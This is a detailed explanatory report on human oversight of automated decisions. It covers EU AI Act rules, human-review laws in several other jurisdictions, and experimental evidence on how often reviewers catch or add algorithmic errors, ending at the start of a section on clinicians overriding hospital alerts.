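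Organisations should check Article 111, because it may exempt systems they already use. According to the European Commission's draft guidelines, the Act applies to high-risk systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 only if their design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The draft predates the Omnibus becoming law, so the 2026 cut-off may have moved.

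The delay was partly because the technical standards were not ready. If a provider follows a harmonised standard whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal, authorities presume that the system meets the corresponding legal requirement. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on high-risk systems in May 2023. They missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline in August 2025.

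The first harmonised standard, EN 18286:2026, arrived in October 2026. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) describes it as a standard for quality management. The rest were still in development that month, so providers had no harmonised standard to follow on human oversight. In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to be more transparent about how AI standards are developed.

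Official guidance on oversight is thin too. The Commission's draft of May 2026 covers only which systems are high-risk, and is not binding. Consultation on the draft closed on 23 July, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded gives the end of 2026 as the target for a final version. The Commission plans separate guidelines on what providers and deployers must do, which would be the natural place to explain Articles 14 and 26. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, already has a guideline devoted to Article 14. It refers to the 2024 text of the Act, but the article has not changed since. Authorities in other countries don't have to follow AESIA's guideline.

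### Whether awareness of automation bias is enough

The main criticism of these rules is that they require overseers to be able to stay aware of automation bias but do not require proof that overseers catch errors. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that it is hard to set clear standards for when oversight is effective, when overseers recognise automation bias, or when they understand a system's limits well enough. It also says that testing for compliance will probably be complex.

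Defenders of the Act can reply that oversight is only one of several safeguards. Article 14 directs oversight in particular at risks that persist despite the other requirements. The provider must also manage risks throughout the system's life, make the system appropriately accurate, state its accuracy in the instructions, and monitor its performance after sale. These duties can make up for weak reviewers. In the earlier loan example, clerks who correct 60% of the software's 50 errors leave 20 in place. Software that made only 20 errors would leave the same number even if the clerks caught none.

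The reply holds for the software's own errors, but none of these duties expressly requires anyone to measure what share of those errors the clerks catch. The accuracy figure in the instructions describes the software alone. The other safeguards may also depend on the clerks, because a provider may count human review among the measures that reduce risk. If the provider assumes that clerks will correct 60% of 50 errors and they correct only 10%, 45 errors remain instead of 20, and the provider may be wrong to conclude that the remaining risk is acceptable.

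The Act does not require a test of overseers, but an authority could use the risk-management duty to close much of this gap. Article 9 requires the provider to judge the remaining risk acceptable and to test the system to find the most suitable risk-management measures. Where that judgement depends on human review, the authority could reasonably ask for evidence that reviewers catch errors at the rate the provider assumed. It could also argue that people cannot "effectively" oversee a system if trained reviewers almost never notice its mistakes. Neither argument is certain to succeed, because Article 14 covers what overseers are able to do rather than how well they do it. A provider that measures the catch rate before December 2027 will be in a much stronger position than one with only training certificates.

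## Human review rules outside the European Union

Few laws outside the EU require providers to build human oversight into their software, as the EU's AI Act will. Some laws instead require a person to make the decision, while others let the affected individual have a person review it afterwards. A third group defines what counts as human involvement and imposes duties, such as giving notice, only when a decision is made without it.

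| Law | Role of the human | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | If no human is meaningfully involved, the organisation owes safeguards, including human intervention on request | In force since 5 February 2026 |
| California privacy regulations | If no human is involved, the business owes notice, an explanation, and an opt-out or human appeal | Duties start on 1 January 2027 |
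| Colorado SB 26-189 | Human review after an adverse decision that software materially influenced, even if a person made it | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | A person makes the final decision at the two highest impact levels | In force for federal departments |
| Quebec's private-sector privacy act, section 12.1 | The individual can put their case to an employee able to review the decision | In force since September 2023 |
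| Brazil's data protection law, Article 20 | Review on request, not necessarily by a person | In force |
| China's Personal Information Protection Law, Article 24 | The individual can refuse a solely automated decision with a major effect | In force since November 2021 |
| South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act, Article 37-2 | The individual can refuse some fully automated decisions or ask for an explanation | In force since March 2024 |

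### The United Kingdom: permission with safeguards

After leaving the EU, the UK kept its own version of the GDPR, including the general prohibition in Article 22. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced that article with four new ones.

Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. Anyone judging whether the involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. If a solely automated decision has legal or similarly significant effects, Article 22C requires the organisation to give the person information about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new articles do not apply to decisions taken before 5 February 2026.

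Article 22B still prohibits organisations from automating decisions based even partly on sensitive data, with two exceptions. The first applies if the person has explicitly consented to all the processing behind the decision. The second applies if there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law.

The reform changes the legal consequences of a poor review. In the EU, a bank whose clerks rubber-stamp automated refusals breaks the law unless an exception in GDPR Article 22 applies. A UK bank that uses no sensitive data can openly automate its refusals if it provides the safeguards and has an ordinary legal ground for using the data. It does not have to show that automation is necessary, and it could limit human review to applicants who ask for it. It breaks the law if it withholds the safeguards in the mistaken belief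 that its clerks' review is meaningful.

That mistake seems to be common. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, studied recruitment tools with the help of more than 30 employers. According to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, many of them described their tools as decision support, but the ICO's evidence suggested that often no person was meaningfully involved.

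While the bill was in Parliament, the Public Law Project, a legal charity, objected that it would remove people's existing right not to have computers make significant decisions about them, except where sensitive data is involved. The UK reform goes further than the EU's Digital Omnibus proposal, which would keep a list of permitted grounds for automated decisions.

Article 22D adds another uncertainty because it lets a minister make regulations, subject to Parliament's approval, declaring that particular arrangements do or do not count as meaningful human involvement. Such regulations could make the rules clearer for companies, but they could also let a weak check count as meaningful.

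The same Act sets a much lower standard of human involvement for the intelligence services. Their decisions are "entirely automated" only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. A decision would probably fall outside that definition if an officer could override it, even if the officer never looked at the file. Police forces must meet the "meaningful" standard, but they can withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation. If they do, a person must meaningfully reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, though the suspect may never know of the decision or the review.

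### The Information Commissioner's five criteria

The Act does not say what makes involvement meaningful. The ICO's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), lists five criteria. ("ADM" stands for automated decision-making.) The human should:

- review the decision at a point where the review can actually affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
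- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should apply these criteria to every decision about a person, and the organisation should record how the reviewer was involved. Spot checks may be a good way to find faults in the software, but they are not enough. If a bank checks 500 of its 10,000 refusals, the other 9,500 are still solely automated, and the bank must provide safeguards for them.

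Human involvement must come before the organisation applies the decision to the person. Designing the system or entering the data does not count. The ICO gives an example of meaningful involvement in which a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late and an HR manager reviews the data before issuing a warning.

ICO guidance uses "must" for legal requirements and "should" for good practice, a convention described by Rijo (2026) in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*. The draft says that involvement must be active and must come in time to change the result, but it introduces the five criteria with "should". An organisation might therefore argue that it can miss one of the criteria and still comply, though it would struggle to do so if the missing one were authority.

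The criteria also don't require reviewers to catch errors, so a trained clerk with full authority who reads every file could meet all five and still miss most of the wrong refusals.

The guidance does not appear to be final. The ICO consulted on it from 31 March to 29 May 2026, and Arnold & Porter's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code* (2026) reported in August that the final version was due that summer. But in a 13 November report on online advertising, the ICO still described its work on automated decisions as forthcoming.

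A statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions should follow in 2027. It will carry more weight than the guidance, because courts will have to take it into account in relevant cases. Until then, the draft guidance is the best indication of what the ICO will expect. Arnold & Porter advise companies to map and document their automated decisions now, including those made with purchased tools. Fines can reach £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

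### Parliament's criticism

In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that the UK's rules are too weak. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), calls for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator. The committee objects that technology companies can pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. Its summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), adds that the UK GDPR's rules on automated decisions need strengthening and that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough.

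The committee would also expect more of the reviewer than the ICO's draft does. According to Crick's *Human rights in the loop* (2026), the committee argues that the reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, not one simply shaped by the system's output. A clerk who sees "refuse" before opening the file might meet the ICO's five criteria but not this standard. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers need permission and practical power to act on their judgement in the time available.

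These are recommendations, and the government had two months to respond. According to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, the government made no commitments by that deadline.

### The duty to inquire when an official relies on AI

The Article 22C safeguards do not apply once a human is meaningfully involved in a decision, but UK public bodies have another duty that still applies. Huq (2026) argues in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that officials who rely on AI recommendations must take reasonable steps to find out whether the system is suitable and reliable.

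The duty comes from a 1976 case about grammar schools in Tameside, near Manchester. A newly elected council wanted to keep selecting pupils for them, and the education secretary ordered it to follow an earlier plan for comprehensive schools. He thought the council could not complete the selection in time because teachers were threatening not to cooperate. Lord Diplock asked whether the minister had addressed the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information to answer it. The minister knew about the threat but had not established whether the council could manage without the teachers, so he had not adequately informed himself.

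Suppose a council uses software to rank families for social housing, and an officer reads each file before deciding. Article 22C does not apply if the officer's involvement is meaningful. On Huq's argument, a family could still challenge the decision if the council relied heavily on the ranking without finding out whether it worked for people in their situation. The council could not answer that challenge by showing that the officer read the file carefully, because such a reading would reveal little about how often the software ranks such families wrongly.

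The family would face a high bar. In a later case, *Plantagenet Alliance*, the court held that it is mainly for the public body to decide how much to investigate. A court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information. A council would probably be safe if it had tested the software on a small sample, but more open to challenge if it had followed nearly every ranking without knowing the error rate.

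Huq reports that Paul Craig, a scholar of administrative law, doubts that this standard is sufficient and suggests closer scrutiny where AI threatens fundamental rights. Huq thinks the present standard is adequate, because the more an authority relies on an AI system, the more central the system's reliability becomes to a rational decision. This argument is persuasive as law, but someone must first find out that officials used AI and how much they relied on it. Article 22C gives no right to that information when a person was meaningfully involved in the decision, so many challenges may never begin.

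### California and Colorado

Whether California's privacy regulations apply, like the UK's articles, depends on human involvement. They cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, which means that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. A reviewer counts only if they know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision.

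If nobody meets that test, a business making significant decisions about housing, lending, education, employment or healthcare must give notice before using the technology and explain its role to anyone who asks. It must also let people opt out unless it qualifies for an exception, such as the one for businesses that let people appeal to a human reviewer with authority to overturn the decision. The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with these duties.

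An earlier draft also covered technology that "substantially facilitated" a human decision, such as by producing a score that was a key factor. The privacy agency dropped this after businesses objected. The change spares companies whose staff make real use of a score from having to offer opt-outs, but like the AI Act's exemptions, it gives companies a reason to overstate their staff's role.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act took the approach that California dropped, covering systems that were a "substantial factor" in a consequential decision even if a person had the last word. Legislators postponed the Act to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law, SB 26-189, that starts on 1 January 2027. The new law covers technology that materially influences decisions in areas such as housing, jobs and lending. After an adverse decision, the company must explain the technology's role and let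 the person correct wrong data. It must also offer meaningful human review as far as is commercially reasonable. Given these changes, the text is worth rechecking before January. Some US states have separate rules on insurers' use of AI.

### Canada: a human before the decision

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments and covers systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them. A department answers a questionnaire about each system, and the answers determine its impact level, from I (brief and reversible effects) to IV (irreversible and permanent effects). The system may decide without direct human involvement at levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at levels III and IV.

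This directs staff time to the decisions where mistakes do the most damage. The weakness is that the department scores its own system, and it saves the cost of an official for every case by choosing a score of II instead of III.

Whether a decision approves or refuses an application can matter as much as its impact level. Canada's immigration department has used software to approve part of the assessment for routine visitor-visa applications, while officers decide on refusals. This prevents refusals by software alone, but wrong approvals can still do harm.

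### Quebec, Brazil, China and South Korea: a human on request

Quebec requires a business to tell people when it makes a decision about them exclusively by automated processing. If they ask, the business must tell them which personal information it used and the main reasons for the decision. It must also let them present observations to an employee who is in a position to review the decision. These rules cover minor decisions as well as significant ones. But the provision does not expressly require the employee to reconsider the case, so a business might comply just by hearing the person's observations.

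Brazil's 2018 data protection law originally gave people a right to have "a natural person" review solely automated decisions that affected their interests. The government removed those words before the law took effect. In 2019 Congress tried to restore human review in some cases, but President Bolsonaro vetoed the provision, arguing that it would make many start-ups' business models unworkable and reduce the supply of credit. People still have a right to a review, but a company may be able to satisfy it by having a second program review the decision. The second program could correct a data-entry error, but might well repeat a mistake that both programs learned from the same past cases. The AI bill that Brazil's Senate passed in December 2024 included a right to human review.

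Under Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, a person can demand an explanation of an automated decision that has a major effect on their rights and interests, and can refuse to have the decision made only by automated means. The article sets no training or authority requirements for the human who takes over.

South Korea gives people a right to refuse fully automated decisions that significantly affect their rights or duties. The company must then stop applying the decision or have a person redo it, unless it has a legitimate reason not to. The right to refuse does not apply where the company relies on consent, a statute or a contract, although the person can still ask for an explanation. Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, separately requires human supervision of high-impact systems such as those used in hiring and lending. The government has promised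 not to impose fines under the Act for at least a year.

### A refused tenant under three laws

A woman applies to rent a flat from a company that manages 5,000 homes. Screening software finds an eviction that belongs to someone else with the same name, gives her a low score and recommends rejecting her application. A clerk confirms the rejection.

The table compares what the applicant could claim in January 2027 under two versions of the clerk's review, assuming the company used no sensitive data. In the first, the clerk confirms the refusal in four seconds. In the second, the clerk understands the score, reads her payslips and references, and could offer her the flat, but believes the eviction record.

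| Law | Clerk confirms in seconds | Clerk reviews the file but misses the error |
|---|---|---|
| UK GDPR | Information about the decision, and a chance to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it | None of these safeguards |
| California regulations | Notice, an explanation, and an opt-out or human appeal | None of these rights |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Notice, an explanation, correction of her data and, where commercially reasonable, human review | The same, if the score materially influenced the refusal |

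In the UK, the ICO's draft supports treating the applicant's four-second refusal as a significant automated decision. It lists access to housing as a relevant effect and gives the example of a lettings platform that automatically assesses prospective tenants. The company may refuse the applicant this way if it provides the required safeguards. But if the score also drew on a disability benefit shown in her bank statements, the decision would probably involve health data. The company would then need to meet one of the Article 22B conditions. If it met none, a later appeal would not cure the breach.

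California's regulations would apply only if the company had annual revenue above about $26.6 million or met one of the tests for businesses that trade in personal data. If they applied, the company could avoid offering an opt-out by letting her appeal the refusal to someone with authority to overturn it.

Under the UK and California rules, a rental applicant has fewer rights if the clerk who mistakenly rejected her considered her case carefully than if the clerk barely looked at it. If the clerk was careful, she loses the right to have a second person look at her case. She can still request her data and have errors corrected under UK law. In the US, the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act requires landlords to tell applicants when they refuse them because of a screening company's report, which applicants can then dispute.

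Colorado avoids that result, but it also imposes duties on companies whose staff already review each file properly. The parties would then argue about how much the score mattered rather than what the clerk did. The company might say that the clerk would have refused her anyway because her income was too low. It could prove this more easily if the clerk had recorded that reason before seeing the score.

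## How often human reviewers catch algorithmic errors

Reviewers may have all the authority, training and information that the law requires and still make decisions less accurate. Whether they help depends on the system's error rate *e*, the reviewer's catch rate *c* and the false-override rate *f*. After review, the error rate is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The first term covers the errors the reviewer misses, and the second the errors the reviewer adds. Review therefore helps only if *ce* is greater than *f*(1 − *e*), which is a simpler form of the earlier condition.

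Suppose a clerk catches 40% of the software's errors but wrongly changes 3% of its correct decisions. If the software gets 5% of 1,000 loan applications wrong, the clerk corrects 20 errors and adds about 28, so the error rate rises to 5.85%.

The next table shows what the same clerk does to the output of a worse system and a better one.

| System's error rate | Error rate after review | Highest false-override rate at which review doesn't add errors |
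|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14.4% | 10% |
| 5% | 5.85% | 2.1% |
| 1% | 3.57% | 0.4% |

The clerk reduces errors when reviewing the worst system but more than triples them when reviewing the best one. Better systems therefore need more careful reviewers, and an update that improves the software can make a helpful review harmful even if the clerk works as before. If the system's error rate is 1%, even a clerk who catches every error does net harm by wrongly changing more than about 1% of the correct decisions.

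The formula treats all errors as equally bad, but some may do more harm than others. If the clerk reviews only refusals, a missed error is a creditworthy applicant turned away, and a false override is a loan to a bad risk. The clerk who raised the error rate to 5.85% would still be worth having if a wrongful refusal did at least 1.4 times as much harm as a bad loan. An organisation that relies on this argument should decide how much weight to give each type of error before it sees the results.

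### Interventions in the wrong places

People who review automated outputs don't always rubber-stamp them. *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) reports an experiment in which reviewers changed most of the recommendations they saw and made the results slightly worse.

The 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich, predicted how American school pupils had ranked in a maths test. They saw nine facts about each of 20 pupils, including family background and favourite subject. They chose to get recommendations from either a statistical model or another person, knowing that both were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. One group had to accept the recommendation, and the other could adjust it.

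People chose the model 66% of the time when they had to accept its answer, and 7 percentage points more often when they could change it. Those who could change it were also more confident in their final predictions, but slightly less accurate. Their predictions missed by 18.0 percentiles on average, compared with 17.4 for the group that could not make changes. This difference was statistically significant.

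The pattern of adjustments is more worrying than the average. Participants adjusted 60% of the recommendations with the largest errors, compared with 64% of those with smaller errors, and they made smaller changes when the errors were largest. Sele and Chugunova conclude that the reviewers failed as an "emergency brake". That standard may be too demanding, because the reviewers had only the nine facts that the model had already used. Nothing on the screen would have revealed the model's worst mistakes, such as a prediction for a pupil who did far better than those facts would suggest.

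*Human-in-the-Loop Oversight of AI is Compromised by Political Preferences* reported a similar result on a much larger scale. In its three experiments, 5,798 people made 115,960 decisions about financial support for locals and immigrants. The reviewers did not reliably correct the algorithm's errors and sometimes added to them. Even with the best remedies tested, they made more errors than the algorithm, so they still introduced more errors than they corrected (*f*(1 − *e*) > *ce*).

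*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, is the full report of the Joint Research Centre study of hiring and banking staff that the EDPS cites. The researchers had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers against the clock and decide how much borrowed money to pay back, then trained models to predict who would do well. Next, 1,411 professionals chose between pairs of these people as job or loan applicants, and earned more if the people they chose had performed well.

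Most of the professionals would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. But they picked the applicant it rated higher only about 55% of the time, even when the difference in ratings was clear. They earned no more than colleagues who had no AI.

### Whether people defer more to a machine

Automation bias would predict that people correct a machine less than they would correct a person. The evidence for this is mixed.

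In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested whether experts correct the same error differently when it is attributed to an AI rather than a person. Education experts saw a piece of student work with a wrong mark, labelled as coming from a person or an AI, and could revise the mark. According to the website Silicon Canals, the participants were 1,339 working teachers in Greece, and the recommended mark was always five. This was too harsh for some teachers' student, who had four of five answers right and deserved an eight, and too generous for others', who had one right and deserved a two. The teachers' revised marks were further from the fair mark when the label said AI. They could have found the fair mark by counting the correct answers, so lack of information does not explain the mistake.

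In Zurich, people were equally likely to adjust a recommendation from the model and one from a person, but they changed the model's by less. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, found no difference in how inclined people were to follow an algorithm or a human expert. They gave 605 people in the Netherlands a prediction that conflicted with other evidence and said that it came from one or the other. Two more studies, of 904 people and 1,345 civil servants, had the same result.

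These null results show only that people deferred no more to an algorithm than to an expert. Reviewers who defer too much to both will still miss errors.

### Biased recommendations and selective adherence

Lawmakers often expect human reviewers to prevent discrimination. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), a University of Washington study, tested this in hiring. Its 528 participants, recruited online, each had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three candidates to interview. Two candidates were white, and two others were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. These four were about equally qualified, and the fifth was plainly unsuitable. Each participant did this four times, first without AI and then with AI recommendations that were balanced, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers based the moderate bias on their measurements of how real language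 models ranked such CVs.

Because participants chose three people, they nearly always had to favour one group. The table shows how often they favoured white candidates for high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner or construction manager.

| AI recommendation | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
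| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

People who showed no preference when deciding alone copied a moderately biased AI almost exactly and resisted a severely biased one only slightly. Hiring experience made no clear difference. When the AI was severely biased against white candidates, even participants who called its recommendations poor were 44.6% less likely to favour those candidates for high-status jobs.

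Any reviewer would struggle to catch much more of the AI's bias by looking at one vacancy at a time. When candidates are equally good, choosing the ones the AI suggests is defensible, and the bias shows up only across many vacancies. Someone other than the reviewer has to compare outcomes between groups.

The professionals in the Joint Research Centre study resisted the AI far more, probably because their applicants differed in education, income and interview scores, which gave them other information to consider. Their decisions were still biased. Without AI, they somewhat favoured women, but a "generic" AI that took gender and nationality into account led them to discriminate against women and Italians. A "fair" AI that ignored both removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

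The generic AI also predicted performance more accurately than the fair one (about 91% against 84%), although Gaudeul and colleagues did not check these figures on separate data. Because the professionals were paid for performance, overriding the discriminatory generic AI could cost them money. Reviewers told to correct "errors" need to know whether that means inaccurate predictions or unfair ones.

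Reviewers may also follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype of the person concerned, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence. In their second study, participants were more likely to accept a prediction that matched stereotypes about an ethnic group, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert.

The third study, of civil servants, found no such pattern. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities relied on an algorithm that used nationality to assess people. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the participants also differed from those in the earlier studies, so the study can't show that the scandal was the cause or that the effect would last.

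Selective adherence can make a single catch rate misleading. Suppose software wrongly refuses 50 immigrants and 50 locals, and a clerk reverses 10 of the immigrants' refusals and 30 of the locals'. The overall catch rate is 40%, but the review has left twice as many immigrants as locals wrongly refused. The welfare experiments suggest that the gap could favour either group, because the reviewers' political preferences shaped which errors they made. An organisation should therefore measure the catch rate separately for each group.

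### When people and AI together beat both

A single experiment can be unrepresentative. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed the differences as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

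People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than people or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). A vendor is likely to quote the first result, which is the right comparison if a person must make the decision anyway. If the question is whether to add a reviewer to a system that could run without one, the comparison should be with the system alone.

People and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI to begin with (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

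One set of experiments in the analysis shows the contrast well, because it used the same design and equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% correct | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

By the formula, people classifying birds must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors, and people judging hotel reviews must have changed at least 5.5% of its correct answers to wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This supports Bainbridge's doubts about asking operators to check a computer that outperforms them.

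The kind of task mattered too. Human-AI combinations lost accuracy when people chose between fixed options (*g* = −0.27), as a clerk does when confirming or reversing a refusal. They did better at creating things such as text or images, although that gain was not statistically significant on its own.

Those experiments ended in June 2023 and mostly used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers, and found much the same. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 results, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the authors checked only small samples by hand, so individual entries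 may be wrong. Still, the two analyses share almost no studies, which makes their agreement more convincing.

The later analysis also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task. At a bank, for example, the software might calculate the risk while the clerk checks the income figures, instead of both judging the whole application. The authors warn that such comparisons between experiments don't prove cause and effect.

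### Why reviewers miss rare errors

Human reviewers probably catch a smaller share of algorithmic errors as those errors become rarer. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered images for target objects, a task resembling baggage screening. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

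People who have found nothing for a long time seem to stop searching each new image sooner and to need stronger evidence before they report a target.

Suppose a clerk reviewing a refusal notices that the applicant's payslip doesn't match the income figure in the software. Such mismatches occur in 80% of wrong refusals and, for harmless reasons, in 5% of correct ones. If the software gets 20% of refusals wrong, a refusal with a mismatch has an 80% chance of being wrong. If it gets only 1% wrong, the chance is 14%, and a clerk who overrode every mismatch would be mistaken about six times out of seven. After enough harmless mismatches, the clerk will learn to ignore mismatches in general, which is partly reasonable, but the catch rate will fall.

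Telling the clerk to be more vigilant won't solve this, since a mismatch is weak evidence of an error when errors are rare. It would be better for the clerk to phone the employer about a mismatch and override only if the call confirms the problem. Calls take time, so a bank that improves its software may need to allow more minutes for each doubtful file, even though there are fewer errors to find.

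The effect also makes the earlier table too optimistic. A clerk who catches 40% of errors when the error rate is 5% may catch only 20% when it is 1%. The clerk would then add more errors than they removed if they wrongly changed more than about 0.2% of the correct decisions.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

Explanations are the most popular remedy, but the evidence for them is weak. In the 2024 meta-analysis, neither explaining the AI's output nor showing its confidence made a significant difference. In the 2026 meta-analysis, people gained more over working alone when the AI gave an explanation, but this result also came from a comparison between experiments. In the Joint Research Centre study, the generic AI influenced the people who used it even though they could all see how gender and nationality affected each grade, and the researchers had warned them that relying on it could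 lead them to discriminate.

Rewarding accuracy and clarifying the instructions worked better. In the welfare experiments, either change lowered the reviewers' error rates, though not to the algorithm's level. Sele and Chugunova also paid participants up to 15 Swiss francs for a close prediction, but the participants still made the recommendations worse. Payment can increase reviewers' effort without giving them the information missing from a file.

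Feedback might help reviewers learn when to trust the system, and the Joint Research Centre's interviewees complained that they never found out whether decisions had been right. Sele and Chugunova deliberately gave no feedback, because in many real uses the right answer isn't available in time. A bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so it would have to give clerks the results of an independent second review.

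Reviewers could also judge the case before they see the algorithm's output. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 150 people in Spain, who read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A supposed AI also gave an assessment, which contradicted the statements in one case.

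In that case, 66% of those who judged before seeing the AI's incorrect assessment gave the right answer, compared with 37% of those who had already seen it. The first group then saw the assessment and had to confirm or change their answer. Only 43% of them were right at that point, which was not significantly better than the 34% in the other group. A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, had the same outcome.

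Hiding a credit score until the clerk has recorded a provisional view may achieve little if the clerk can then change that view unnoticed. Agudo and colleagues propose that the person decide first, the AI give a second opinion, and a third party settle disagreements. They did not test this arrangement, and it takes more work because the clerk has to assess every file in full.

The same experiment shows why override rates are a poor measure of successful oversight. Of the 150 participants, 125 rejected the AI's wrong assessment, but only 58 of them gave the right answer. The other 67 chose another wrong answer, mostly "medium".

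Wilson and colleagues tested an intervention closer to workplace bias training. Some participants took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status, before choosing candidates. Choices that went against the usual stereotypes rose by about 13%. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but no individual comparison was, so it would be unwise to rely on this result alone.

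### How far the results carry over to real work

Laboratory results probably overstate, in some ways, how often reviewers catch errors. Agudo and colleagues' AI was wrong in a third of cases, and the Greek teachers saw a mark that was always wrong. Real systems usually err less often, so the low-prevalence effect should make real reviewers miss a larger share of errors. Participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment also worked for only about 25 minutes, while a clerk may work through the same queue for years.

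In other ways, laboratory experiments may understate how well reviewers catch errors. Participants usually have only the information given to the system, whereas a clerk may be able to phone the applicant. In a study summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, child-welfare workers overcame a tool's miscalculated inputs because they could look up the correct data. Many participants are also students or low-paid online workers, and the 2026 meta-analysis found that online workers benefited less from AI than others did. Lack of expertise does not fully explain the mistakes, though, since teachers and bankers made the same kinds.

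Rates of error detection in the laboratory and the workplace can be hard to compare. Agudo and colleagues modelled their task on RisCanvi, which predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend, and were surprised that so few participants accepted the AI's errors. Officials who use RisCanvi reportedly disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although just 18% of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. But the 3.2% covers all of RisCanvi's assessments, while the laboratory figure covers only wrong outputs. Officials could reject many of the wrong assessments and still rarely disagree overall if most assessments were correct. A high-risk rating also isn't necessarily wrong when a prisoner doesn't reoffend, since it may only mean that the risk is higher than for other prisoners.

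The direction of these findings would probably hold in an office, particularly the harm from overriding a system that is better than its reviewers, but the percentages may not. A bank that wants to know its own catch and false-override rates will have to measure them with its own clerks, on a set of cases where the software is wrong about as often as it is in real use.

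## Clinical alerts and clinician overrides

Hospitals offer some of the best evidence on how people treat automated advice in real work, because their software has logged warnings and doctors' responses for more than twenty years. This software, called clinical decision support, gives clinicians warnings, risk estimates or suggestions about a particular patient while they work. It has four main forms, and an override looks different in each.

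| Form | Example | What an override is |
|---|---|---|
| Interruptive alert | A window opens when a doctor prescribes penicillin to a patient with a recorded allergy | The doctor closes the window and keeps the order, often after choosing a reason |
| Passive flag | A coloured icon appears beside a blood result | The clinician does nothing, and the record may not show whether they saw the icon |
| Risk score | A number for the patient's risk of sepsis rises above the hospital's threshold | The clinician does not start the expected checks |
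| Image annotation | Software outlines a possible tumour on a scan | The radiologist dismisses the outline, or reports something the software did not mark |

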